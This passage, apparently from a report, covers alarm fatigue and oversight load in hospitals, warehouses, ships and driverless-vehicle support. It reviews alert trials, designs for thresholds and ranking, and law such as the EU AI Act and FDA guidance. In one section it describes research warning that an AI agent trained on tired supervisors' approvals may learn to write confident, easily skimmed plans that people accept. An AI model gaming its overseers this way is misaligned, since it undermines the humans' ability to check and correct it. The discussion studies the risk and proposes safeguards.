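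It is more useful for a manager to compare the errors the next system would prevent with those it would cause in the supervisor's other work. The University of Michigan's figures for the original Epic sepsis model allow a rough estimate. The model flagged 6,971 hospital stays, including those of 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time. If each flagged stay produced one alert, and one alert in four reached a nurse who was preparing a medicine, the alerts would cause about 1,700 interruptions. If interruptions caused the rise in major errors that Westbrook and Woods found, and each of four interruptions contributed equally to it, each would add 0.6 percentage points to the risk. The alerts would then cause about ten major medication errors.

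Even with a poor model, 183 chances to treat sepsis earlier seem to outweigh ten major errors, provided staff act on the alerts. If they dismissed nine in ten without looking, only about 18 chances would remain, and the nurses would still have been interrupted 1,700 times.

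## Which changes reduce the load without causing missed events?

A change should be judged both by how far it cuts alerts or workload and by whether it increases missed events or harm, because a hospital can always cut alerts by switching systems off. *Reducing Alarm Burden in a Level IV Neonatal Intensive Care Unit* (McCauley, Schroeder and colleagues, 2021) describes a Mayo Clinic unit that set targets for both in advance. Each baby there set off an average of 14 oxygen alarms an hour that ended by themselves. The team aimed to halve that number within six months without significantly reducing the time babies spent with their blood oxygen in the target range of 90 to 95 per cent.

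Because harm is rare, most projects count emergency calls and transfers to intensive care instead.

### Thresholds and delays

At UCSF Health in San Francisco, patients on continuous oxygen monitors set off an average of 58 low-oxygen alarms a day each. The monitors sounded when blood oxygen fell below 92 per cent. Wendy Horton, an executive there, reported in Becker's Hospital Review that a clinical team found half of the alarms ended within 30 seconds, and in 70 per cent of them blood oxygen never fell below 88 per cent. Lowering the limit to 88 per cent would therefore cut the alarms to about 17 per patient per day, and would delay detection by only 11 seconds.

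Those 11 seconds apply only to patients whose oxygen keeps falling. A patient who drifts down to 90 per cent and stays there all night no longer sets off an alarm. For some people with chronic lung disease 90 per cent is normal, but after surgery it could be an early sign of pneumonia. UCSF tried the new limit on two units, where staff tracked emergencies and harm. Horton wrote that the hospital was still watching how patients fared, so only the fall in alarms is clear so far.

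A monitor can also wait before it sounds an alarm. Yang, Su and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Alarm Fatigue and Improving the Bedside Experience by Reducing Nonactionable Alarms*, tested this in a cardiac unit and an intensive care unit at Stanford's children's hospital. The wait was shorter for lower oxygen readings: 60 seconds at 80 to 89 per cent, 30 seconds at 70 to 79 per cent and 15 seconds at 60 to 69 per cent. Below 60 per cent, the alarm sounded at once. Children whose heart defects keep their oxygen low had separate settings.

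The researchers changed two other alarms as well. They set the breathing-rate alarm to sound only above 100 breaths a minute, with a separate alarm if breathing nearly stopped. A child breathing 80 times a minute, which is fast at any age, would no longer set it off. The alarm for extra heartbeats now needed 20 in a minute. An earlier poster, Yang, Su and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating Alarm Fatigue and Improving the Care Provider, Patient and Family Experience*, gives the average number of alarms per patient per day:

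| Alarm | Cardiac unit, before | Cardiac unit, after | Intensive care, before | Intensive care, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxygen | 16.9 | 6.0 | 10.3 | 2.9 |
| Breathing rate | 7.5 | 2.5 | 8.6 | 3.2 |
| Extra heartbeats | 1.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The average total fell by about two-thirds in both units. The published paper reports larger falls of 82 and 75 per cent because it compares medians, which are hardly affected by a few patients with very many alarms. The reduction was still 74 per cent after two years, according to Philips' *Mitigating Alarm Fatigue and Improving the Bedside Experience by Reducing Nonactionable Alarms* (2026), a summary by a company that makes monitors.

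Emergency calls, urgent transfers and cardiac arrests did not increase. Yang and colleagues compared a year before the change with a year after it, which is better than comparing only the four weeks in which they counted alarms, but they could still have missed an increase in rare events. The two units had about 2,000 patient-days in four weeks, or about 26,000 in a year. If one arrest occurred per 1,000 patient-days, a rise from 26 arrests a year to 39 could still be due to chance. The project also had no comparison group, and the COVID-19 pandemic began between the two counts. Nurses said they could respond to alarms better, but families did not report better sleep.

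Another summary from Philips (2026) describes a programme that silenced alarms in patients' rooms but still notified staff. It ran for three and a half years with no change in emergency team calls or transfers to intensive care. A hospital can also check which events new alarm limits would miss before it adopts them. Fierce Healthcare's *Data-driven parameters can help reduce alarm fatigue* describes researchers at the same Stanford hospital who looked up children's heart and breathing rates just before emergency calls and arrests over one year. If a child's rates fell inside the proposed limits, the new alarm would have missed that emergency.

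New alarm settings don't always help the staff. *Changes in Default Alarm Settings and Standard In-Service are Insufficient* (Sowan, Gomez and colleagues, 2016) reports on a pilot project in a Texas intensive care unit. The hospital changed the default settings of its heart monitors and trained its nurses, but this was not enough to improve alarm fatigue.

### Quiet displays

A system can show a warning without interrupting anyone. The strongest trial of this is *Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System* (Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues, 2024). CONCERN is a machine-learning model that uses signs of worry in nurses' record-keeping to estimate the risk that a patient will get worse in the next 24 hours. Nurses who are uneasy about a patient tend to take extra readings and write more comments than the rules require. The model updates its estimate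 every hour, and staff see a green, yellow or red icon beside each patient's name on the list that appears when they log in. A double click shows the reasons.

The researchers randomly assigned 74 hospital units in two health systems in the north-eastern United States, 37 to use the icon and 37 to carry on as usual. The analysis covered 60,893 hospital stays. According to NEJM Journal Watch, the in-hospital death rate was 0.55 per cent with the icon and 0.95 per cent without it, or one fewer death for every 250 patients. After adjustment for age, illness and other factors, the risk of death was 36 per cent lower with the icon, with a plausible range of 22 to 47 per cent.

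Patients also went home about 15 hours sooner, after a raw average of 157.9 hours instead of 172.7. That is a reduction of 8.6 per cent, which matches the adjusted ratio of 0.914 that Rossetti and colleagues report, although they give the reduction as 11.2 per cent.

Unplanned transfers to intensive care were 25 per cent more likely with the icon. Rossetti and colleagues interpret this as earlier rescue, which fits the lower death rate. But the extra transfers meant more work for intensive care staff. Peter Liu, who reviewed the trial for other clinicians, advised hospitals to increase their intensive care capacity before adopting the system.

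The effect on deaths may be smaller than it appears, because the researchers left out patients who had a do-not-resuscitate order before any emergency. If the red icon prompted doctors to discuss end-of-life care earlier, the count would have excluded more dying patients in the units with the icon. The rate of cardiac arrests also did not differ significantly between the groups.

The trial compared a quiet icon with no icon, not with an interrupting alert, so it cannot show that quiet warnings work better than loud ones. It also didn't measure nurses' workload, though an icon on a list they already open can't add much. CONCERN also depends on how nurses write in the record. If AI scribes and apps begin to fill it in, the extra comments that reveal a nurse's worry may become rarer or lose their meaning, and the model would have to be retrained.

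### Alerts for a team that has time to act

An icon works only if someone looks at it, but software can also alert a rapid response team directly, which spares the bedside nurse an interruption. Many hospitals have such a team, usually critical care staff who come to the bedside when a ward patient gets worse.

*A randomized trial of real-time automated clinical deterioration alerts* (2014) tested alert software on eight wards in St. Louis. The software sent its alerts to a response nurse who had no other clinical duties and had to respond within 20 minutes. An earlier trial on wards at the same hospital, *A trial of a real-time Alert for clinical deterioration*, had found no clear benefit from alerting only the ward nurses. In the 2014 trial, the software hid the alert for a random half of the 571 patients who triggered one.

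Among patients whose alerts reached the nurse, 17.8 per cent were transferred to intensive care and 7.3 per cent died, compared with 18.2 and 7.7 per cent of patients whose alerts did not. The first group stayed 8.4 days on average and the second 9.4. The trial was designed to detect a drop of eight percentage points in transfers, so it was too small to detect anything less than a very large effect on them.

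The designers had also chosen a threshold that would limit alerts to an estimated one or two per ward per day. It caught about 40 per cent of patients who would need intensive care, so for every 30 of these patients the software identified, it would miss about 45. The designers expected 40 per cent of flagged patients to need intensive care, but in the trial only about 18 per cent did.

Larger studies since then have found fewer deaths, though none of them randomly assigned patients. *Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In-Hospital Clinical Deterioration* (Escobar, Liu and colleagues, 2020) describes hospitals that used a predictive model to decide which patients their response teams should see. Deaths within 30 days of an alert were 16 per cent lower than in a comparison group.

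Thomas Nahass and his co-workers published the newest study in *NEJM AI* in July 2026. It covers 23,132 high-risk patients in 11 New Jersey hospitals that use the Epic Deterioration Index, a machine-learning score from 0 to 100. The software recalculates the score every 15 minutes and messages the response team's phones when it passes 60. *RWJBarnabas sees 15% drop in mortality with Epic predictive tool*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that the hospitals chose to alert the team rather than the bedside nurse to limit the burden and avoid delays. They also adjusted the alerts after finding them too sensitive, and tried them in one hospital before the rest.

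According to Rutgers Health's *RWJBarnabas Health and Rutgers Researchers Find AI Tool Helps Detect Patients*, deaths among high-risk patients fell from 23.1 to 18.6 per cent. Response teams saw more of these patients, 37.5 per cent compared with 25.3 per cent before, but transfers to intensive care did not rise significantly.

The odds of death fell by 24 per cent before adjustment and 18 per cent after it, so a change in the mix of patients explains part of the fall. Some other differences would be hard to adjust for. For example, if staff took readings more often once they knew about the score, more patients with a brief bad spell would pass 60 and count as high-risk. The high-risk group would then include healthier people, and its death rate would fall even if care had not improved. The researchers credit the whole package of training, alerts and team visits, and cannot separate the effect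 of sending alerts to the team. Pennic (2026), in *RWJBarnabas Links Real-Time Epic EDI Alerts Directly to Rapid Response Teams*, writes that the study "proved" its case, which is too strong for a before-and-after comparison.

A study of the same score, *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (2024), supports a causal effect more directly. It covers 9,938 patients at one academic hospital, where an alert prompted nurses and doctors to assess the patient together. The researchers compared patients whose scores were just above the alert threshold with those just below it, who should have been almost equally ill. Patients above the threshold were 10.4 percentage points less likely to need a response team, move to intensive care or suffer a cardiac arrest.

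That study counted a visit from the response team as a bad outcome, while the New Jersey system was meant to increase visits. A hospital that judges its alerts by the number of team visits could therefore reach opposite conclusions from equally good results, so deaths are a clearer measure. The benefit also probably comes more from the response than from the score, since *Epic deterioration index falls short* in Becker's Hospital Review describes a comparison in which other early warning tools predicted deterioration more accurately.

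Alerts to individual doctors can work too. *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* (2024) describes a randomised trial with 39 physicians and 15,965 patients. An AI system read heart traces and warned the physician when it predicted a high risk of death. In the alert group, 3.6 per cent of patients died within 90 days, significantly fewer than in the comparison group.

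Sending an alert to a team moves work from one person to another. If a hospital's team receives 20 alerts a day and each visit takes 30 minutes, the visits take ten hours, or 42 per cent of a 24-hour day. If the hospital lowers the alert threshold and alerts double, the team is busy 83 per cent of the time, and patients start to wait for it.

### Merging, ranking and retiring alerts

The simplest form of merging is to stop one system from sending repeat alerts. At Duke, software recalculates each patient's risk every 20 minutes, according to DIHI, the university's health innovation institute. After it pages staff about a patient, it sends no more pages about that patient for six hours. A patient whose risk stays high would otherwise trigger up to 18 pages in that time.

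The New Jersey hospitals also merge alerts from separate systems. Pennic reports that the software sends no message if the patient has had a response team visit or a sepsis alert in the previous six hours, or is already receiving intensive or comfort care. But if a busy nurse dismissed a sepsis alert at noon, the rule also blocks a deterioration alert at 2 p.m., and the patient gets no visit even though both systems flagged them. It would be safer to pause alerts only after someone has recorded seeing the patient.

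Repeated alerts can also carry information. *Effectiveness of Remote Patient Monitoring Equipped With an Early Warning System* compared several alert rules on the same ward patients, 38 who deteriorated and 867 who did not. Patients who went on to intensive care had more alerts, and more critical alerts, than patients who went home. A system could therefore hold back repeats but send one more alert if the score keeps rising. The New Jersey hospitals are now working on alerts for patients whose scores are rising fast.

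When several alerts wait at once, software can put them in order. Queueing theory has a standard rule for this, which ranks each alert by:

$$\frac{p\,h}{s}$$

Here *p* is the probability that the alert is real, *h* is the harm each minute of waiting does if it is, and *s* is the time needed to deal with it. Suppose a fall alert is 30 per cent likely to be real, each minute of waiting does ten units of harm, and a visit takes two minutes. Its score is 1.5. A sepsis alert that is 50 per cent likely to be real, with one unit of harm a minute and a five-minute visit, scores 0.1. The nurse should go to the fall alert first, although the sepsis alert is more likely to be real.

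To use the rule, a hospital needs a value of *p* that means the same thing for every system. A score of 60 from one vendor rarely means the same as a 60 from another, so the hospital has to work out from its own records how often each was right. Alerts near the bottom of the list also need a time limit, or staff may never answer them on a busy night.

Some alerts are better removed. *An algorithm strategy for precise patient monitoring in a connected healthcare enterprise* revisits the San Francisco alarms that Drew and colleagues checked. Of six kinds of heart rhythm alarm, the least accurate was right 3.3 per cent of the time and the most accurate 68.7 per cent. For four of the six, the best response was unclear even when the alarm was true. The obvious alarms to remove are those that are rarely right and lead to no clear action. Accuracy alone is a poor guide, because detecting one stopped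 heart justifies many false alarms.

A rule for adding alerts matters as much, since most wards gain systems faster than they lose them. One approach is to limit alerts by the time nurses have for them. If a nurse can spend ten minutes of each hour on alerts and each takes two minutes, the limit is five per nurse per hour, and a new system that would exceed it has to replace an existing one.

The new system should also be judged by how many events it catches that existing systems miss. Suppose a model finds 20 of 30 sepsis cases in a trial and raises 300 false alerts. If nurses or older systems had already found 18 of the 20, the ward would be accepting 300 false alerts for two extra cases. Brigham and Women's runs each new alert silently before launch, and a hospital could use that period to compare the alert with the systems already running.

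### One AI layer over the others

An AI system could read the output of all the others and show the nurse a single summary. Amazon's Project Eluna does something like this for warehouse managers. Davidson, Ray and colleagues (2025), in *An Iterative, User-Centered Design of a Clinical Decision Support System*, asked ten intensive care clinicians what they would want from a system that combines medical records with data from wearable sensors, cameras and the room. The clinicians wanted a short summary of each patient, with details on request, and alerts that go to the right person for the task. Several thought the system would help at shift changes. The strongest argument for such a system came from one attending doctor, who said that most medical errors come from poor prioritising or from things that people miss.

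The clinicians also worried that a rule forcing them to act on a high score would lead to unnecessary tests and treatment. Only one of the ten was a nurse, though nurses would receive many of the alerts.

There is little evidence yet that a summary layer is safe. Cameron reports in *AI Cuts ICU Alarm Fatigue by 58%, CalmWave Trial Shows* that CalmWave cut nonactionable alarms by 58 per cent in a project with Wellstar Health System. CalmWave's software analysed past intensive care data, so the project could show which alarms the software would have removed, but not how nurses would behave with fewer alarms. *Can we improve healthcare with centralized management systems*, a review of hospital command centres, found that most systems for detecting deterioration run only in particular clinical areas and are not integrated on a larger scale. A summary layer would first need a reliable connection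 to each system.

St. Luke's, a health system in Pennsylvania, already has a central layer in which a person does part of the summarising. When a patient's Epic score passes 60, an alert goes to a remote centre where a nurse watches the status of all patients on three screens, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *St. Luke’s Health Network uses AI tool to reduce cardiac arrests* (2026). Some alerts also go straight to the patient's own team. St. Luke's reports that cardiac arrests fell by 34 per cent between 2022 and 2024, and that survival after an arrest rose from 24 to 36 per cent. These figures have no comparison group, and hospitals were still recovering from the pandemic in 2022.

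A central layer also creates a single point of failure. If five systems send their alerts through one layer and it breaks, the ward loses every warning at once instead of just one kind, and the screen may look the same as on a quiet night. *Effect of an automated notification system for deteriorating ward patients* notes that industries with very high safety standards build in redundancy so that one failed part cannot bring down the whole system. The article recommends automatic messages to staff outside the ward as a second route, because hospitals otherwise depend on one person at the bedside to raise the alarm. Replacing separate alerts with a central layer reduces the number of routes.

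The layer can also hold back true alerts while it is working normally. If each system catches 80 per cent of real events and the layer holds back 5 per cent of true alerts, the ward is alerted to 76 per cent of real events. That loss may be worth accepting if nurses respond much better to the remaining alerts. Nobody on the ward will see which alerts the layer held back, so someone has to check a sample of them regularly.

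Summaries need to be verified too, and omissions are the hardest errors to catch. If the sepsis model rates a patient as high-risk and the deterioration score rates her as safe, a summary that reads "stable, monitor" hides a disagreement the nurse needed to know about. To limit the damage, the most serious alarms should bypass the summary, and the summary should show where its sources disagree. The screen should also show when each source last sent data, so that staff can tell a system with no alerts from one that has failed.

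### Staffing, breaks and planted tests

Managers can also change the work around the systems. The queueing figures suggest staffing for the busiest hour rather than the average one. Suppose remote assistants receive 30 requests in the busiest hour, 12 in an average hour and four in the quietest, and each request takes three minutes. One person could handle the average hour and be busy 60 per cent of the time. The busiest hour brings 90 minutes of work, so it takes three people to keep each one busy less than 70 per cent of the time. The quietest hour needs one, who will be busy 20 per cent of the time and may struggle to stay alert.

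Breaks and rotation address that second problem. Mackworth's watchers needed a break after about half an hour, but changing people that often takes time. If each handover takes five minutes, handovers use 17 per cent of a 30-minute turn and 4 per cent of a two-hour turn. Short turns therefore suit work that is quick to hand over, such as watching video of sleeping patients, and longer turns suit work such as following a ship through a busy strait. There seem to be no trials of rotation among people who supervise several AI systems, so the best interval is a guess.

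Planted test events can show whether a supervisor is still noticing problems. A children's hospital project described by AHRQ (2024), the US agency for research on healthcare quality, timed nurses' responses to simulated critical alarms. After a series of changes, staff received fewer alarm notifications, nurses reported fewer delayed responses, and responses to the simulated alarms became faster. This is one of the few projects to measure, without waiting for a patient to be harmed, both the load and the response to critical events.

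A few planted events give little information about how well one person detects problems. Suppose a good supervisor misses 20 per cent of events and a tired one 40 per cent, and a manager plants ten events and investigates anyone who misses four or more. The manager will wrongly investigate about 12 per cent of good supervisors and overlook about 38 per cent of tired ones. Planted events work better for comparing shifts or wards, with results pooled over many people. They also take time from real work, and supervisors who find out about them may dismiss a real event as a test.

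Automation can adjust to how busy someone is, for example by handling the remote video worker's routine messages only during the 6.30 a.m. rush. The trigger should be something the system can count, such as the number of requests waiting, rather than pupil size or heart rate. It also needs two thresholds, such as on at four waiting requests and off at one, so that tasks do not keep moving between the worker and the software. Because the software takes over when the supervisor has the least attention to spare for checking it, this approach is safest for tasks where a mistake is easy to see and undo.

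### Proposals for people who oversee AI agents

Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi make a broader set of proposals in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*. They argue that supervising agents gradually wears down the skills it requires. When an agent keeps asking permission to continue, people eventually approve without reading. If developers then train the agent on those approvals, it learns to produce plans that tired people accept, for example by writing confident summaries that are easy to skim.

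Some proposed changes would reduce the load. Developers can decide in advance which actions an agent may take alone and which need approval, have software check whatever needs no judgement, and group related actions for review. Suppose an agent asks a warehouse manager for approval 40 times a shift and the manager spends 30 seconds on each request, or 20 minutes in total. If only the five actions that cannot be undone need approval, the manager can spend two minutes on each and save half the time. However, the 35 unreviewed actions may include a mistake that later actions depend on.

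Other proposals add work to keep people thinking. People would record their own decision before seeing the agent's recommendation, or answer a question such as "What evidence would change your mind?" A nurse with 50 alerts a shift can't do this for each one, so these measures suit rare and serious decisions, such as a radiologist's reading of a difficult scan.

Mitchell and colleagues also propose monitoring the supervisors. If the time spent on each review falls while the approval rate stays the same, the supervisor may be paying less attention. A supervisor who misses a planted error could then take a break, change tasks or be retrained. They admit that this is workplace surveillance, that managers could use the data to judge performance, and that people may learn to satisfy the measure, for instance by leaving a page open before approving it. A supervisor may also speed up because they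 have become more skilled.

The recommendations for organisations are compulsory breaks, rotation between AI-assisted and unassisted work, and shared responsibility for long or high-stakes tasks. Supervisors should regularly do the underlying job without AI, have the expertise to judge the output, gain nothing from approving it, and not have output targets that penalise careful checking. The last recommendation is relevant to warehouse managers, who are responsible for both the number of packages and the software's mistakes.

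The paper answers several objections. People may not adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines, because an agent takes actions, while a search engine returns results for a person to judge. Better explanations may not solve the problem, because people rarely read them closely, and explanations can be wrong or increase trust that the system has not earned. Safety rules require supervision now, even if more reliable AI might make it unnecessary. The paper most readily concedes that users may dislike tools that make them think harder. It bases its argument on earlier research and does not test its proposals. Because it recommends using many of them together, it would also be hard to learn which ones worked.

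### Redesigning one ward's alerts

The changes can be combined in a hypothetical ward with 30 patients and six nurses on a 12-hour shift. Ten patients have continuous oxygen monitors that each alarm 58 times a day, the rate at UCSF, for a total of 290 alarms a shift. Five predictive models also send the nurses alerts.

Two patients per shift have a high deterioration score for four hours, and the software repeats its alert every 15 minutes. As in the earlier example of positive predictive value, the sepsis model has 80 per cent sensitivity and 90 per cent specificity, and 1 per cent of patients have sepsis. The models for falls, pressure sores and readmission each raise three alerts a shift.

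The hospital lowers the oxygen limit to 88 per cent. It sends the deterioration alert to the response team, at most once every six hours per patient. It raises the sepsis threshold, which increases specificity to 98 per cent but reduces sensitivity to 70 per cent. Patients who score between the old and new thresholds get a yellow icon instead of an alert. Alerts about pressure sores and readmission move to a list that nurses read once a day, because neither needs a response within minutes.

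| Alert | Alerts to nurses per shift, before | Alerts to nurses per shift, after | Real events per 100 shifts that lose their alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low oxygen | 290 | 87 | 5 |
| Deterioration score | 32 | 0 | 4 |
| Sepsis | 3.2 | 0.8 | 3 |
| Falls | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Pressure sores and readmission | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Whole ward | 334 | 91 | 12 |
| Each nurse | 56 | 15 | – |

Most of the improvement comes from changing the oxygen monitors. If the hospital changed only the five predictive models, each nurse would still have 49 alerts a shift. The response team gets two new alerts a shift from this ward, which would add up to 40 in a hospital with 20 such wards.

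The estimate of 12 lost alerts depends on assumptions. Three are for sepsis and follow from the model's accuracy, since the ward sees 30 cases in 100 shifts and the model now flags 21 instead of 24. Five are for low oxygen, if 100 patients need help for it in 100 shifts and five of them settle between 88 and 91 per cent. Four are for deterioration, if 40 patients need urgent care and four of them get worse again during the six-hour pause. Nurses might still find most of the 12 cases on their rounds or from the yellow icons, but later.

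The ward must weigh this against the real events that nurses used to miss among 334 alerts. The old systems alerted staff to 164 real events in 100 shifts and the new ones to 152. If staff used to respond in time to 80 per cent of the real alerts, they dealt with 131 events. To do as well after the change, they would have to respond in time to just over 86 per cent. That seems achievable with about a quarter as many alerts, but the evidence that fewer alerts lead to better responses comes mostly from comparisons that could not rule out other causes.

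The ward would find it hard to check this by itself. It would need about 600 real alerts before the change and 600 after to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an improvement from 80 to 86 per cent, and collecting them would take more than six months for each period. Ten similar wards could collect that many in about three weeks before the change and three weeks after. If five of them kept the old settings throughout, the hospital could also tell whether something else had changed.

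## What do laws and standards require of employers and manufacturers?

Most rules on automated systems require employers to put someone in charge of the systems or to write down how staff should respond to them. Few limit how much one person has to watch, check or answer. A hospital could follow most of these rules and still give one nurse more alerts than she has time to handle.

### The EU AI Act

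The main duties in the European Union's AI Act concern "high-risk" systems, which include software that manages workers and the AI in many medical devices. The Act calls the company that develops a system the provider, and the organisation that uses it, such as a hospital or warehouse, the deployer.

The current text of the European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for faults, interpret its output, override it, stop it and "remain aware" of automation bias. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

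Amazon mostly told its US warehouse managers not to override its staffing program. A European employer that did the same with a high-risk system would struggle to show that its managers had the required authority. Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) lists task allocation among the high-risk uses. But the Act covers it only when it depends on a worker's behaviour or personal traits, so a program that moves people based only on package volume might not be covered.

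Neither article limits how many systems one person oversees or sets a minimum time for each. A court could read "necessary support" to include enough time, but Article 26 also leaves deployers free to organise their own resources. The duties apply to each system separately, so if five high-risk programs send alerts to the same nurse, each provider can show that a trained nurse can oversee its product, but nobody has to show that she can oversee all five.

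These duties are not yet in force. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them a few days before they were due to start in August 2026. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) gives the new dates:

| High-risk system | When the oversight duties apply |
|---|---|
| Software for listed uses, such as managing and evaluating workers | From 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products under EU safety law, such as medical devices | From 2 August 2028 |
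| Systems already on the market by those dates | Only if their design changes significantly afterwards |
| Older systems intended for public authorities | By 2 August 2030 in any case |

A private hospital that buys a predictive model in early 2028 could therefore use it for years without these duties. The oversight articles also do not apply directly to ships' equipment or road vehicles, which have their own EU safety laws.

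Technical standards could fill in the missing detail, since a provider that follows the official ones is presumed to comply with the Act. But the standards bodies have missed two deadlines, and by October 2026 they had published only one standard, on quality management, according to the European Parliament's regularly updated timeline, *AI Act* (2025).

### Awareness is not attention

Tiredness, workload and task complexity contribute to automation bias, and the employer controls most of them. Yet as Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) point out in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, the Act mentions automation bias only in the provider's duties. They argue that deployers should share the duty wherever they control the causes. They also warn that providers may treat it as a duty to notify and simply add a paragraph about automation bias to the manual, although a warning does not make staff less tired.

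Compliance checks could have the same weakness. *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025) describes a hypothetical checklist with items such as whether the overseer has had training and whether there is a stop button. An overloaded supervisor could pass every item. Some companies assume that an organisational chart is enough to prove oversight, according to *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

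Other lawyers and researchers think the existing wording demands more. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) reads "effectively overseen" as requiring a person who is prepared and in a position to intervene, not merely present. Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, takes a similar view but adds that a regulator can see only whether the employer assigned and trained someone, which is weak evidence that the person can catch an error. This reading would help supervisors only if someone could prove that oversight had failed.

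It is difficult to tell from a single mistake whether software influenced a doctor's decision. If doctors working alone would make the same error in 20 per cent of such cases, a doctor who accepted one wrong recommendation might have made that error without the software. If she accepted 12 out of 20 wrong recommendations, chance alone would produce at least that many errors only about once in 10,000 times. To make this comparison, the hospital would need to know which recommendations were wrong.

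Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that experts could instead examine the conditions of the work, including when people approved decisions. An approval two seconds after a two-page summary appeared is good evidence that nobody read the summary. Deployers must keep a high-risk system's automatically generated logs for at least six months, so investigators may have some of this evidence.

Pressure to avoid automation bias could also go too far. A provider that fears a fine might design its system in a way that leads people to reject good advice, and the resulting errors would be more likely to harm the patient than the provider.

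### Alarm rules for hospitals

The Joint Commission, a private body that accredits most US hospitals, has had an alarm requirement since 2014. The current version is in the Commission's *National Performance Goals* (2025), which took effect in January 2026. A hospital must identify its most important alarms, considering the risk to patients and whether a signal adds unnecessarily to alarm fatigue. It must then have written policies on suitable settings, who may change them or switch an alarm off, and how staff monitor and respond to alarms.

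The hospital does not have to meet any limit on alarms per bed or per nurse. In principle, the San Francisco intensive care units with 187 audible alarms per bed per day could have met the requirement with well-documented policies. The policies are still useful, because a nurse who wants to raise an alarm threshold for a patient with lung disease needs to know who can approve it. If the hospital has named that person, it can respond the same night. But the requirement covers "clinical alarm systems", and it is unclear whether that includes messages from a predictive model.

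Staffing rules address load more directly. One of the Joint Commission's 2026 goals is that nurse staffing must be sufficient "to meet patient needs", according to Dinsmore's *Joint Commission Mandates Nurse Staffing as National Performance Goal for 2026*. Dinsmore, a law firm, presents this as a new national standard, but OR Manager's *Joint Commission releases National Performance Goal briefs* (2025) reports that the goals contain no new requirements. "Sufficient" is also a much weaker requirement than a number. California law sets numbers, including a maximum of two intensive care patients per nurse. That limits workload, but it doesn't account for how many systems each patient comes with.

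### When decision-support software is a medical device

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates some clinical software as a medical device. In 2016, Congress exempted clinical software that meets four criteria. It must not analyse medical images or signals, it must work with medical information, and it must support a health professional's decision. The professional must also be able to review the basis for a recommendation independently and not rely primarily on the software. The FDA's current guidance on applying these criteria is *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026).

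The FDA's January 2026 guidance relaxed the 2022 version. Software that offers a single recommendation can now be exempt from regulation if only one option is clinically appropriate, and so can some software that produces risk scores. Mondaq's *A Relaxing 2026?* (2026) explains that software for urgent decisions used to be ruled out of the exemption almost automatically. The FDA now weighs urgency under the fourth criterion, because clinicians in a hurry have less time to consider other information and are more prone to automation bias. One passage still contains the old rule on urgency, which may be an oversight, according to the National Law Review.

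Cooley, a law firm that advises software makers, objects in *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) that the FDA supports its concern about automation bias with a single article from 2004. That criticism is fair, but there is better evidence for the concern, including the mammogram experiment, although it did not test time pressure.

A sepsis alert that needs a response within hours is probably still a device. If so, its maker has to satisfy the FDA about that product and its intended use, but the FDA does not consider the nurse's other alerts. Makers of exempt software do not have to show the FDA anything, including how often their alerts are right. In August 2026, the FDA asked for comments on how to regulate devices that use generative AI, including how to monitor them after release (FDA, 2026).

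### Ships' bridges and remote assistants

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, adopted standards for managing bridge alerts in 2010. They divide alerts into emergency alarms, alarms, warnings and cautions, and describe a central display where officers can see and acknowledge them. The standards are meant to spare officers needless noise, but they don't include a benchmark for alarms per ten minutes like the one used in industry. Two modern cruise ships with equipment meant to coordinate alerts still averaged 22 bridge alarms an hour.

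Another IMO rule requires most seagoing ships to have a watch alarm, which checks that someone on the bridge is awake. The captain sets it to an interval of three to 12 minutes. If nobody on the bridge responds in that time, a light flashes, then an alarm sounds on the bridge, and then the system calls the captain or another officer. The watch alarm also adds one more signal for the person on watch to answer.

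To limit fatigue at sea, international rules require crew to have at least ten hours of rest in any 24-hour period and 77 hours in any seven days. An engineer on call whose rest is broken by a call-out must also get compensatory rest. This helps an engineer who has to go down to the engine room at 3 a.m., but one who silences the alarm from the cabin and lies awake for an hour may not count as having been called out.

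The United States has no federal standards on remote assistance for driverless vehicles. On 31 March 2026, Senator Markey's office (2026) announced that he was working on a bill to introduce soon. He also asked the federal road safety regulator to investigate the companies' practices. The bill would cover assistants' location and qualifications, communication delays and reporting. The announcement does not mention a limit on vehicles per assistant or on how long a vehicle may wait. The reporting rules could still be useful if they made companies disclose how often vehicles request assistance.

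Federal rules limit truck drivers to 11 hours of driving after ten hours off duty. These limits are for people who drive, so they do not clearly protect an assistant who spends a 12-hour shift advising 30 driverless trucks.

### Mental load as a workplace hazard

The International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN agency for work, lists work intensification and "technostress" among the risks of digital tools in *Revolutionizing health and safety* (2025). The report mentions cognitive overload in connection with virtual reality, such as headsets used in training, but not with supervising several systems. The ILO calls regular risk assessment essential and wants workers to take part from the design stage, but the report is non-binding guidance.

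Rosen, Donoghue and colleagues (2022), in *Cognitive automation*, a report for the EU's workplace safety agency, listed workload first among the psychosocial effects of AI. They had little evidence to draw on, since only four of the 33 research reviews on AI that they screened had any implications for workers' safety and health.

European employers must nevertheless assess these risks, because a 1989 EU directive requires them to evaluate risks in every aspect of work, including the choice of equipment. A 1990 directive on display screens specifically names mental stress and requires employers to plan the day so that breaks or changes of activity regularly interrupt screen work. Of all the rules here, this break requirement comes closest to limiting the load itself. The 1990 directive would plainly apply to a remote worker who watches patients on video all night, but it excludes computers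 on board ships and other means of transport.

In the United States, employers have a general duty to protect workers from recognised hazards likely to cause death or serious physical harm. There is no federal standard on mental workload. When a tired nurse's mistake injures someone, it is usually the patient, whom workplace safety law does not cover.

### A right to override

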